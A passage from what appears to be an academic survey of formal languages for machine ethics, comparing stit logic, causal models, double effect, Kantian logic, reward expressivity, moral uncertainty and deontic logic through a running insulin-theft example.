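Suppose Hal's delivery is one hour away. If he waits, he either lives (*h*₁) or dies (*h*₂). If he takes the insulin, both people live (*h*₃), only Hal dies (*h*₄), only Carla dies (*h*₅) or both die (*h*₆). His choices are {*h*₁, *h*₂} and {*h*₃, *h*₄, *h*₅, *h*₆}. On *h*₅ Carla dies, but Hal has not seen to it that she dies, because his choice left open *h*₃, where she lives. If no replacement insulin existed and she died on all four histories after the theft, Hal would have seen to her death. Probabilities play no part in this, so even a theft that killed Carla 99 times in 100 would not count as seeing to her death.

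The condition also has the odd consequence that if Carla is beyond help and dies on every history, Hal and everyone else see to it that she dies, whatever they do. Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, therefore add a negative condition that *A* must be false on some other history through the same moment.

*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca 2023) uses a stronger negative condition to separate doing from allowing. Here ◇ means "on some history through this moment". Hal is actively responsible for *A* if [Hal] *A* ∧ ◇[Hal] ¬*A* holds, meaning that he saw to it that *A* and could have ensured the opposite. He is passively responsible if *A* ∧ ◇[Hal] ¬*A* holds, meaning that *A* happened and he could have ensured that it didn't. In the insulin model Carla is sure to live if Hal waits, so on *h*₅ he is passively responsible for her death. This connects him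 with her death, but it oddly describes his burglary as a failure to prevent it.

The stronger condition can also excuse people too easily, and Ramírez Abarca calls it a policy of "leniency on blameworthy agents". Suppose Carla has a weak heart and might die tonight even if Hal stays at home. Then nothing Hal can choose ensures that she lives, so he is not responsible for her death in either sense, even if the theft was certain to kill her.

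None of this refers to Hal's mind. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) notes that classical stit theory leaves out attitudes such as awareness and purpose. Adding a knowledge operator separates what an agent can do from what he can do knowingly. If Carla's fridge holds two unlabelled vials and one is insulin, Hal has a choice that saves him, but he cannot *knowingly* save himself because he can't tell which vial to take. Ramírez Abarca adds operators for knowledge and intention, which give three increasingly strict grades of responsibility: causing something, causing it knowingly, and causing it knowingly and on purpose.

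Ramírez Abarca leaves open whether any program can decide which formulas of the full logic, with these additions, are satisfiable. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, prove that a logic with choice, time and obligation is decidable, but theirs has no operators for knowledge or intention. They report that even a closely related temporal stit logic without obligation is complete for doubly exponential time, which means that the worst cases take time on the order of 2 to the power of an exponential.

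### What would have happened otherwise

Most people would say that on *h*₅ Hal's theft killed Carla, even though she might have survived it. A causal model can express this. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a software library for judging actions with such models. HERA stands for hybrid ethical reasoning agents. Each model lists the available actions and their possible consequences, with a utility for each, and what the agent intends by each action. A *structural equation* determines whether each consequence occurs, given the actions and the other consequences. The equations must not form a loop.

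HERA uses a *but-for test*. A fact *y* is a but-for cause of *z* if both hold and *z* would be false if someone set *y* to false and left the other equations in force. A later version of HERA, which Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) describe in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, also has variables for background facts. With one for whether Carla finds replacement insulin, her equation might be:

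Carla dies := Hal takes the insulin ∧ ¬(Carla finds a replacement)

On *h*₅ she finds none and dies. If we set the theft to false, she lives, so the theft caused her death. This test compares *h*₅ with what would have happened if Hal had waited, whereas the stit condition compares it with everything that could have followed the same choice.

The but-for test fails when a harm would have happened anyway. In a dilemma that Lindner and colleagues model, an overloaded boat will sink with four people aboard unless the crew throw the heaviest person into the sea. That person dies if the crew throw them overboard or the boat sinks. If the throw is set to false, the boat sinks and the heaviest person still dies, so the throw is not a but-for cause of their death. HERA's version of double effect therefore permits the throw. By the same test, Hal would not cause Carla's death if another burglar would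 otherwise have taken her insulin an hour later. Joseph Halpern gives more elaborate definitions of causation, but the HERA paper sets them aside as unnecessary for its purposes.

### Double effect, clause by clause

The doctrine of double effect, which concerns actions with both good and bad effects, allows some harm as a side effect but never as a means. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel) divides the doctrine into five clauses, each of which places a requirement on the model.

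| Clause | What the model must contain |
|---|---|
| The act itself is good or neutral | A value for the act, separate from the values of its effects |
| The agent intends some good effect | The agent's goals |
| The agent intends no bad effect | The agent's goals, and which effects are bad |
| No bad effect is a means to a good one | Causal links between effects |
| The good effects sufficiently outweigh the bad | Values that can be added up or compared |

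A reward function can express proportion. It is less useful for expressing the moral status of the act itself, because once a designer has added the value of lying to the value of its results, nobody can recover the two values from the total. It also does not represent goals or causal links between effects.

Two well-known cases show why the links matter. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which stops it and kills him. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel assign a value of 5 to the five people's survival and −5 to their deaths, and 1 to the one person's survival and −1 to his death. In both cases, the final state has a value of 5 − 1 = 4 if the agent acts and 1 − 5 = −4 if the agent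 does nothing.

If we write each case as a decision process with two actions and two final states, the processes differ only in the names of the actions and states, so any rule that uses only transition probabilities and rewards must give the same verdict on both. Utilitarianism does this, requiring the bystander to act in both cases. Double effect, however, permits diverting the trolley but forbids pushing the man. A designer could get this result from a decision process by adding the fact "someone died as a means" and penalising it, but then the designer has done the moral analysis and the specification contains only its result.

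In the planning version, the program tests whether an effect is a means by deleting it and running the plan again. If it deletes the man's death in the switch case, the trolley still takes the side track and the five still live, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, pushing the man has a single effect, which changes him from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track". Without this effect, he stays on the bridge and the five die, so his death is a means.

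However, this verdict depends on how the writer describes the man. Suppose the description used one fact for his location and another for whether he is alive, and anyone on the track would stop the trolley. Deleting his death would then leave a living man on the track and a stopped trolley, so his death would not be a means. The program would still forbid the push, but only because Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel also mark pushing as bad in itself.

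Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, avoid this problem with a cruder test. They remove every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, and check whether the good effect still follows. Removing the statements about the man leaves nothing to stop the trolley, however the writer describes his position. They concede that this definition is "far from perfect" because it gives unintuitive results when the two effects involve the same object. In their simulation, which has two people in danger instead of five, the switch and footbridge cases differ only on the means clause, and the program checks that clause in under half a second for each case.

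### Judging whole plans

These principles usually apply to single acts, but a robot's plan may contain dozens of them. Judging each act alone would forbid a utilitarian robot from accepting a small loss now for a large gain later. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel therefore extend each principle to whole plans and work out how hard it is to check whether a given plan satisfies it.

| Principle | A plan passes if | Difficulty of checking |
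|---|---|---|
| Deontology | None of its actions is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable state is better than its final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Skipping any of its actions, alone or together, would prevent none of the harm in its final state | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would prevent any of the harm in its final state | PSPACE-complete |
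| No instrumental harm | No harm in its final state is a means to a goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It satisfies all five clauses | co-NP-complete |

The PSPACE-complete problems here are as hard as deciding whether any plan exists, because the program must consider everything else the robot could have done. The Asimovian principle, named after Isaac Asimov's law that robots must neither cause harm nor allow it through inaction, also forbids every plan in both trolley cases, including doing nothing. Double effect is easier to check because its proportion clause requires only that the final state have positive total value, not that it be the best available.

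Checking for means is still difficult, because several actions may contribute to the same result. If a plan turns on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object, removing the light from only one of them leaves the object visible, so the program must remove it from both. But if a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses doesn't change the lamp's final state, so the program must remove only one. The program therefore has to try every combination of relevant effects, and a plan with 20 such effects has over a million combinations. Given a combination that shows a violation, the program can confirm it quickly, but no method can always determine in polynomial time whether such a combination exists unless P = NP.

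The planning model is deterministic, so it cannot represent Hal's probability of 0.6. It also evaluates only the final state, which allows a robot to hurt someone if it heals them by the end. State enrichment again fixes this second problem, by adding a permanent fact that records the injury.

### Intentions as statements in a logic

HERA's models simply list intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord instead reason about them in the *deontic cognitive event calculus*, which extends the event calculus with operators for conditional obligation and for what agents know, believe, desire and intend. The expression **I**(*a*, *t*, *A*) means that agent *a* intends *A* at time *t*, and *A* can be about another agent's beliefs.

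Ordinary first-order logic cannot treat knowledge or intention as another relation, because it lets us replace any name with another name for the same thing. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, and Moe owns the knife. First-order logic would let us conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, even if the detective has never heard of Moe. Similarly, Hal may intend to take the vial on the shelf without intending to take Carla's last vial, although they are the same vial.

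In the trolley simulations, the program derives the agent's intention from an obligation that the writer supplies. The writer states that the agent ought to save the people on the track. Because the agent knows what situation it is in and believes that it has this obligation, a rule of the calculus yields the intention to save them. A theorem prover checks that the act is not provably forbidden and that the agent intends a good effect and no bad one.

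Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also propose a further clause, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, but leave it out of the formal version because it requires hard counterfactual reasoning. They define double effect outside the calculus, so their version cannot yet express "the nurse knows that the robot's action satisfies double effect", which a hospital might well want to write. The calculus has no probabilities, although *Strength Factors* (2017) proposes a system of uncertainty for logics of this family. Like the situation calculus, the calculus allows questions that no program can settle. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, report that researchers have also used it to model virtue ethics and weakness of will, and argue that such logics need new methods of automated proof.

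An intention operator cannot capture double effect if its rules count too much as intended. In Ramírez Abarca's logic, agents intend everything they know to be settled and whatever follows from their intentions. A bystander who intends to divert the trolley, and knows it is settled that diverting it will kill the man, therefore intends his death. This removes the difference between aiming at a death and foreseeing it, so the switch case fails the clause against intending harm.

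### An act together with its purpose

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) presents the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), a quantified modal logic based on Immanuel Kant's principle that you should act only on a *maxim* that you could also will as a universal law. A maxim has the form "I will do this act for this purpose", which Olson writes as For(act, purpose). Permission and obligation apply to this pair rather than to the act alone. Acting on a maxim implies doing the act, willing the purpose and taking the act to be a cause of the purpose.

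The test first turns the maxim into a law under which everyone with that purpose does that kind of act, then checks whether willing both the law and the maxim leads to a contradiction. Olson follows Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard in looking for a practical contradiction, which arises if the act would no longer achieve its purpose when everyone did it.

In Olson's first case, Karli falsely promises to repay Jan in order to get money to travel. The program needs three background facts: somebody else wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. If everyone who wanted travel money made false promises, nobody would believe Karli and she would get nothing. FULL therefore classifies her maxim as impermissible.

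The fact about belief is far too strong, since people still believe promises after somebody has broken one. It also makes the universal law unnecessary, because Karli's own false promise is enough to destroy everyone's trust, so her maxim contradicts itself before anyone else acts on it. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures, and that "all" and "some" cannot express this. The logic would need quantifiers like "most" and "few".

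The universal law affects the outcome in the second case, in which Karli murders a rival candidate to get a job and keep it. The background facts are that somebody else wants to be hired over Karli, and that murder secures her the job only if nobody murders her. Under the law, the other candidate murders Karli, so her plan fails.

In the third case, Karli never helps anyone, so that she can have leisure time. The program must be given the facts that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can live without some help from others. It also has a rule that only the living can will anything. If nobody helped anyone, Karli would be dead and could not will her maxim. Olson derives an obligation to help somebody at some point. But because obligations also apply to an act and a purpose together, the formula literally obliges Karli to help somebody *in order to have leisure time*, which is hardly how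 Kant would have stated the duty.

The approach is attractive because none of these background facts is a moral rule. But choosing the right description of the act probably still takes moral judgement, as Olson accepts. If Karli's maxim is to "destroy a collection of cells", the murder may pass the test.

### Does intention belong in the specification?

A sceptic could say that intentions matter when we judge a person, but that a specification only has to tell a machine what to do. Olson mentions a company that reduces pollution for good publicity rather than out of duty. We may think less of the company, but it should reduce the pollution either way.

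A more technical version of the objection is that a program can work out an agent's intentions from its utilities. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord answer that winning a million dollars has high utility, yet most rational people don't intend to win it, because they know they almost certainly won't. This shows that utilities alone are not enough, but not that intentions add anything to a complete decision process, which also includes probabilities. In their other example, two self-driving cars must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs. They stipulate that the cars have the same utilities, but a sceptic will reply that a car that likes killing dogs has different ones.

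The footbridge case is a better answer because, to distinguish it from the switch case, a program needs the goal and the causal route to that goal, but not access to anyone's inner life. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that a planning problem already states its goal. A pure reward maximiser has no stated goal, so they suggest that the designer add one and break each state into separate facts with their own values. They accept that nobody can verify that a system satisfies double effect if it reveals only its inputs and outputs.

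So the sceptic may be right about motives such as vanity or a liking for killing dogs, which a specification can probably leave out. But the language needs to represent goals and means, because a hospital that accepts double effect must be able to write it down. A language that couldn't represent goals would rule out the hospital's view without any argument against it.

HERA's later version includes another of Kant's principles, which requires that anyone an action uses as a means also benefit from one of the action's goals. Dennis and colleagues found that users had difficulty specifying the goals of each action, so they now ask only for the goals of the whole system. The program treats any of these goals that an action causes as a goal of that action. A robot that exploits a patient can therefore pass the test if its action causes one of the listed goals, even by accident, and the patient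 benefits from it.

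## Objectives: one reward, several, or conditions on whole histories

A goal such as "keep Hal alive" only separates success from failure. A specification also needs an objective that ranks policies or histories if a planner is to compare policies that succeed with different probabilities, or decide what to do when Hal's survival conflicts with Carla's.

### Five ways to write an objective

Here *J*(π) is the score of policy π, and E is the average over the histories that π may produce.

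| Formalism | Definition |
|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | *J*(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)], with 0 ≤ γ < 1 |
| Vector reward with Pareto dominance | π dominates π′ if *J*ᵢ(π) ≥ *J*ᵢ(π′) for every *i*, and *J*ᵢ(π) > *J*ᵢ(π′) for some *i* |
| Lexicographic order | π beats π′ if *J*ₖ(π) > *J*ₖ(π′) at the first *k* where they differ |
| Linear temporal logic (LTL) | *J*(π) = the probability that formula φ is true of the history |
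| Reward machine | *J*(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *R*ₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)], where a small machine that reads the history selects each *R*ₜ |

A *Markov* reward depends only on the latest step. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The insulin model lasts only two hours, so it needs no discounting (γ = 1). With a reward of −10 for each death, Hal's three policies keep their earlier values of −5, −8 and −8.4. The choice of γ has moral consequences, because with γ = 0.5 per hour, three deaths two hours from now count for less than one death now.

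A single reward also fixes an exchange rate between harms. Kolker and colleagues point out that if an injury counts −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which few people believe. A vector reward avoids this by scoring each concern separately. In Hal's case, we can separate the two people's deaths:

| Policy | Single reward | Hal's component | Carla's component |
|---|---|---|---|
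| Take at once | −5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Wait one hour, then take | −8 | −7 | −1 |
| Wait both hours | −8.4 | −8.4 | 0 |

No policy here dominates another, so Hal cannot use Pareto dominance to choose between them. He could choose by weighting the two components. If his component has weight *w* and Carla's has 1 − *w*, taking the insulin at once is best when *w* is above about 0.3, and waiting throughout is best when it is below. The middle policy is not best under any weights, although neither of the others dominates it. But if Hal may choose at random, he can take the insulin at once with probability 0.4 and otherwise wait throughout. This scores −6.04 for him and −1 for Carla, which dominates the middle policy. So whether a policy is defensible can depend on whether the language allows random choice.

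Hal waits throughout under a lexicographic order that puts Carla's component first. He would wait even if the theft put her at a one-in-a-million risk, because his survival counts only when his options carry exactly the same risk for her.

LTL describes whole histories by adding four operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not": next, always, eventually and until. "Always, if Hal has taken the insulin, he eventually pays" is an LTL formula. The formula is either true or false of a given history, so a policy's score is the probability that it is true. Over two hours, a policy that steals with probability one in a million scores 0.999999 on "never steal", whereas the absolute theory of theft ranks it equal to a policy that is certain to steal. If the same temptation recurs forever, though, any fixed chance of giving in above zero makes theft eventually certain, and the score drops to zero.

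A reward machine has a few internal states. One for Hal's debt might have two, "clear" and "in debt". Theft moves the machine to "in debt", where Hal receives a reward of −1 for each day without payment, and payment moves it back to "clear". This is state enrichment again, except that the record belongs to the objective instead of the environment. Rewarding the payment itself would be a mistake, because if that reward exceeded the penalty for the theft, Hal would do best to steal and repay as often as possible.

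Shao (2025) explains in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that most learning methods for LTL objectives turn the formula into an automaton, combine its states with those of the environment, and construct a reward for the combined model. Shao adds that earlier methods guaranteed to find the best policy were impractical because they needed very large amounts of experience and it was unclear how to set their parameters.

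### What a single reward takes for granted

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one reward. This *reward hypothesis* would, in principle, make the other formalisms unnecessary.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial order over policies, and a partial order over histories of a fixed length. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the robot's position.

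Another of their examples can easily be made into a fairness problem. Suppose a robot delivers one vial in the morning and one in the evening, each to either Hal or Carla, and the state records only the time of day. Only the two policies that give each person one vial are acceptable. If *m* and *e* are the rewards for a morning and an evening delivery, these policies score *m*(Hal) + *e*(Carla) and *m*(Carla) + *e*(Hal), while the other two score *m*(Hal) + *e*(Hal) and *m*(Carla) + *e*(Carla). Both pairs add up the same four rewards, so the two acceptable policies cannot both score above the other two. The problem disappears if the state also records who got the morning vial.

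Such cases don't seem rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also give an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists and returns one if it does. It is of limited help to machine ethics because it needs the acceptable policies as input, so somebody must already have decided what the robot may do. Another of their theorems matters more for a rule that has to work in many places. It shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward suits them all, which was also the problem with the fine for theft in Hal's case.

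In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that a Markov reward can represent preferences between probability distributions over histories if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. They have also formalised this theorem in the proof checker Lean. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility.

- Completeness: any two distributions are comparable, even if only as equally good.
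- Transitivity: if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
- Independence: mixing *A* and *B* with the same chance of *C* does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if *B* lies between *A* and *C*, some mixture of *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step *t* before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1.

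Several ordinary moral views violate at least one of these. Someone who thinks justice and mercy are incomparable rejects completeness. The lexicographic order that puts Carla first violates continuity. It ranks both people living above only Hal dying, and only Hal dying above only Carla dying. Any mixture of the best and worst outcomes that leaves Carla some chance of dying is worse than Hal's certain death, and a mixture without that chance is better, so no mixture is exactly as good as Hal's certain death.

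Limits on risk violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small abstract example. In Hal's case, suppose the rule is to minimise expected deaths while keeping Carla's risk of dying at or below 0.10. Taking the insulin at once breaks the limit, so waiting an hour first is better. Now suppose that each plan goes ahead only with probability 0.4, and otherwise Hal waits throughout. Carla's risk from the immediate theft falls to 0.10, which the rule allows, and expected deaths are about 0.70, against 0.82 for the plan with the delay, so the immediate theft is now better. It is odd to forbid a theft outright and then prefer a 0.4 chance of it, though a regulator might accept this for a rule that covers thousands of households.

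The fifth axiom is probably the most restrictive for ethics. It gives a history *h* after a step *t* the value

*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*).

Suppose that when Hal owes Carla nothing, paying her is exactly as good as not paying, so the difference in value is zero. Multiplying that difference by any factor gives zero, so paying her after a theft is also no better than not paying. Paying after a theft can be better only if what Hal observes when he pays includes the debt, which makes it a different step from paying when he owes nothing.

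Bowling and colleagues therefore neither confirm nor refute the reward hypothesis. A defender could say that preferences that break the axioms are confused, which is plausible for the reversal over Carla's risk but much less plausible for debts. Recording the debt resolves that case, but recording more information cannot make a lexicographic order continuous. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) instead gives up continuity. It extends Melvin Hausner's lexicographic version of utility theory to sequences of events and derives a recursive equation for a utility with two levels. This keeps some of the structure that makes ordinary decision processes convenient to solve.

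### Seventeen formalisms compared

If one reward is not enough, a single richer formalism would be a convenient replacement. Subramani and colleagues looked for one among 17 candidates. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first formalism can produce every ranking of policies that the second can.

Each of the following five can express a task that none of the other four can.

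| Formalism | Score of a policy | What it is suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Limit average reward | The long-run average of *R* per step | Conduct in the long run |
| LTL | The probability that φ is true | All-or-nothing conditions on a history |
| Reward machine | E[Σ γᵗ *R*ₜ] | Graded rewards that depend on the past |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | *f*(E[Σ γᵗ *R*]) | Thresholds |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | E[Σ γᵗ (*R* − α*F*(π(*s*ₜ)))] | How a policy spreads its choices |

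The proofs rest on fairly simple limitations. A long-run average ignores anything that happens only at the start, so it cannot penalise a single early theft if everything afterwards is the same. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces one history, and an LTL formula is either true or false of that history, so LTL cannot rank three such policies as good, middling and bad. A reward machine's score changes only slightly when a policy changes slightly, whereas scores from LTL and long-run averages can jump, as with the temptation that recurs forever.

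An outer nonlinear reward applies a function *f* after taking the average. If *f* is 1 when Hal's chance of survival is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the objective is to reach 0.5, and a higher chance adds nothing. No formalism that gives each history a number and averages the numbers can express this, because if it rewards survival at all, a higher chance of survival always scores higher.

Some formalisms further up the ranking can reproduce all five, including one that gives a number to each probability distribution over histories. The formalism at the top lists the policies from best to worst. It can express any objective, but it doesn't show why one policy is better than another. Lexicographic orders come close to the top. Some of them have no equivalent in any formalism that gives each policy a single number, because each level of Carla's risk would need a separate interval of the number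 line with room for every level of Hal's, and there are more levels than separate intervals.

Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable, but they do not prove it, and they leave the trade-off between expressive power and tractability to later research. Some of the equivalences they find are unlikely to help in practice. One requires a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which could mean 108 functions for the small insulin model, with its six states and three actions. Another encodes an entire history in the digits of one real number, which a computer with finite precision cannot do.

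The comparison covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and *stationary* policies, whose choices depend only on the current state. Hal's plan to wait an hour and then take the insulin is not stationary unless the state includes the time. If policies may depend on the past, parts of the ranking change. For example, one formalism near the top, which ranks policies by how often they are expected to make each transition, can no longer express everything a reward machine can.

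When only finitely many histories are possible and policies matter only through the histories they produce, any ranking of policies that cannot be expressed by assigning a number to each whole history violates independence or continuity. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether to give up such objectives or the axioms they violate. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) adds that expressive power is only one property of a language for goals, and that Markov rewards are popular largely because they suit existing algorithms. A designer with a deadline may reasonably choose a Markov reward for that reason, but should then check which moral distinctions it leaves out.

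### The fair lottery

Suppose Hal and Carla both need the only remaining dose and have equally good claims to it. Many people think a hospital should toss a coin instead of simply choosing one of them. Let *u*(H) be the value of giving the dose to Hal and *u*(C) the value of giving it to Carla. A fair toss has the expected value

½ *u*(H) + ½ *u*(C).

An average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers, so the toss cannot be better than both direct choices. At best it ties with them, when *u*(H) = *u*(C). *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves more generally that, for Markov rewards, any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies is also optimal. So no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

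The problem comes from the independence axiom. If giving the dose to Hal is exactly as good as giving it to Carla, independence implies that a coin toss between them is just as good as either. Someone who prefers the toss cares about how the hospital chooses as well as who receives the dose.

The writer can avoid this problem by making the toss an event in the model. The robot gets a new action, "toss", and the specification adds a bonus *b* when the robot gives the dose to the winner. The toss then scores ½ *u*(H) + ½ *u*(C) + *b*, which beats both direct choices if their values are equal and *b* is positive. This also works for people who, like Kolker and colleagues, exclude random policies, because the robot's policy can be deterministic even though the coin is random.

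But someone must choose the size of the bonus *b*, and that determines how many extra expected deaths the robot will accept for the sake of fairness. Suppose the dose would certainly save Hal but would save Carla only with probability 0.7, and each death still counts −10. Giving it to Hal scores −10, giving it to Carla scores −13, and tossing the coin scores −11.5 + *b*. If *b* is 2, the robot tosses the coin and accepts 0.15 extra expected deaths. That may be right, but whoever approves the specification should know that a bonus of 2 has this effect. The state must also record the result of the toss, because if tossing alone earned the bonus, the robot could keep tossing to collect more, or ignore the result.

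Regularised reinforcement learning avoids the extra event because the function *F* in its score applies to the policy's probabilities. *F* can penalise any departure from an even split between "give to Hal" and "give to Carla". However, it depends only on those probabilities and not on the state, so the same penalty applies on a day when Hal is dying and Carla needs nothing. A designer could make the reward large enough to override the penalty that day, but the reward would then still have to specify how much weight fairness gets.

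### Ranked values over time

A list of values in order of priority is easier for most people to read than a reward function. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* uses such a list, in which each value is an LTL formula about a finite history, such as "if the weather is cold, close external doors immediately after opening them". Whoever writes the specification sorts the values into levels, and the program compares two plans at the highest level where they satisfy different values.

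The comparison has two versions. In the qualitative version, a plan is better at that level only if it satisfies every value the other plan satisfies there and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value that the other violates, neither is better. The quantitative version counts the values each plan satisfies at that level. This settles more cases, but two minor values can outweigh a serious one placed at the same level.

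The paper's example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying everywhere and dangerous near the operating theatre. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to be annoying. Its desires are to reach its destination and to do so without delay. A number called the *degree of morality* determines where these desires rank relative to the values. At degree 3 they rank below both values, so the robot asks the person to move. At degree 2 they rank below safety but above not annoying people, so the robot sounds the horn, except near the theatre, where that would be dangerous.

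The paper suggests degree 2 for an urgent delivery to a patient in surgery. This is strange, since the patient's need is surely a moral reason, not a desire that competes with morality. The formalism also cannot express when the degree should change, so somebody has to change it from outside or write a separate specification for emergencies.

Checking which of two given plans is better takes polynomial time. Deciding whether any plan satisfies all the values is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning, and so is deciding whether a given plan is unbeaten. The ranking also keeps explanations short, because when one plan beats another, the program can report the level that decided it. A hospital committee could understand an explanation such as "the horn is dangerous here" without help.

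This clarity partly depends on leaving out degrees and probabilities. The framework covers one agent in a known, deterministic environment, and it is poorly suited to values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees. "Carla never dies" is either true or false of a plan. The framework cannot represent a theft that leaves her with a 0.25 chance of dying, so the ranking could apply only to a changed version of Hal's problem.

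### Uncertainty about the moral theory

So far, the writer has known which objective is right. Under moral uncertainty, the specification contains several theories and may give each a *credence*, the probability that the theory is correct. The obvious method is to average the theories' scores, weighted by credence, just as expected reward averages reward over outcomes.

Suppose the credence is 0.8 in the utilitarianism that scores Hal's policies −5, −8 and −8.4, and 0.2 in a theory that forbids theft and is indifferent to everything else. The second theory needs a score for theft, say −*k*. Taking the insulin at once then scores 0.8 × (−5) − 0.2*k* = −4 − 0.2*k*, and waiting throughout scores 0.8 × (−8.4) = −6.72. Hal should take the insulin at once if *k* is below 13.6 and wait if it is above. But a theory that only forbids theft does not determine *k*, and utilitarianism does not determine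 how bad a theft is in units of death. If *k* is infinite, as an absolutist might insist, Hal should wait even if the credence in the ban is only 0.001.

One response is to rescale each theory so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Taking the insulin at once then has a combined score of 0.8, and waiting throughout has 0.2. If we add a third action that nobody would choose, burning down both houses, it certainly kills both people. Utilitarianism gives it −20, and we can assume that the ban on theft treats it as being as bad as theft. Arson is now the worst option on the utilitarian scale, so waiting throughout rises from 0 to about 0.77 on that scale. Its combined score becomes 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2, or about 0.82, which beats the 0.8 for taking the insulin at once. Hal now has to wait only because arson was added to the list of actions, so with this method, deciding which actions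 to list is partly a moral choice.

Voting is another way to avoid a common scale. Kolker and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning system by Ecoffet and Lehman in which theories vote at each step and have a limited budget of votes. In a simple vote weighted by credence, a theory with credence 0.8 would always win. With a budget, a theory can save its votes for the decisions that matter most to it, so the theory that bans theft might influence the decision about the burglary and leave lesser choices to utilitarianism.

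The methods require different declarations:

| Method | What the specification must declare |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | Credences, a score for every outcome under every theory, and a common scale |
| Rescaled average | Credences, scores under each theory, and the full list of options that fixes each scale |
| Voting with a budget | Credences, scores under each theory, the size of the budget, and the voting rule |

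Voting lets moral theories be combined without a common scale. But according to Kolker and colleagues, Ecoffet and Lehman's system still represents each theory's preferences only as utilities, and it handles uncertain outcomes by averaging. An absolute ban on theft therefore has to be written as a finite penalty, and if the chance of theft is small enough, the expected penalty is close to zero.

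## Norms: obligations, permissions and what follows a violation

An objective ranks everything Hal might do from better to worse. A norm instead separates conduct that complies from conduct that does not, usually without any measure of how bad a violation is. People tend to state norms incompletely ("you should pay her back"), but a program may need up to six parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Bearer | Hal |
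| Condition | He has taken Carla's insulin and has money |
| Modality | Obligatory (the alternatives are forbidden and permitted) |
| Content | He pays Carla for the insulin |
| Deadline | Within seven days |
| Sanction or repair | If he misses the deadline, he also pays a late fee |

Norms also differ from hard constraints. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, take the main difference to be that people can violate norms. A hard constraint, such as a precondition in a planning language, removes the option, whereas Hal can steal despite the ban on theft. The ban still applies after he has stolen. It is the reason he owes Carla anything, and it forbids him to take a second vial. A language for norms therefore has to describe both what Hal ought to have done and what he did, and the best-known logic of norms fails when the two differ.

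### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic grew out of modal logic, which studies necessity and possibility. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* credits a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright with essentially founding the field. The system that became standard has one basic operator, O, where O*A* means that *A* ought to be the case. *A* is forbidden if O¬*A* holds, and permitted if O¬*A* does not hold.

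The semantics uses *possible worlds*, each of which makes every basic statement true or false. For each world *w*, some worlds are ideal relative to *w*, meaning that everything that ought to be the case in *w* is the case in them. The truth condition is:

*w* ⊨ O*A* if and only if *v* ⊨ *A* for every world *v* that is ideal relative to *w*.

Two axioms do most of the work:

- K: O(*A* → *B*) → (O*A* → O*B*)
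- D: O*A* → ¬O¬*A*

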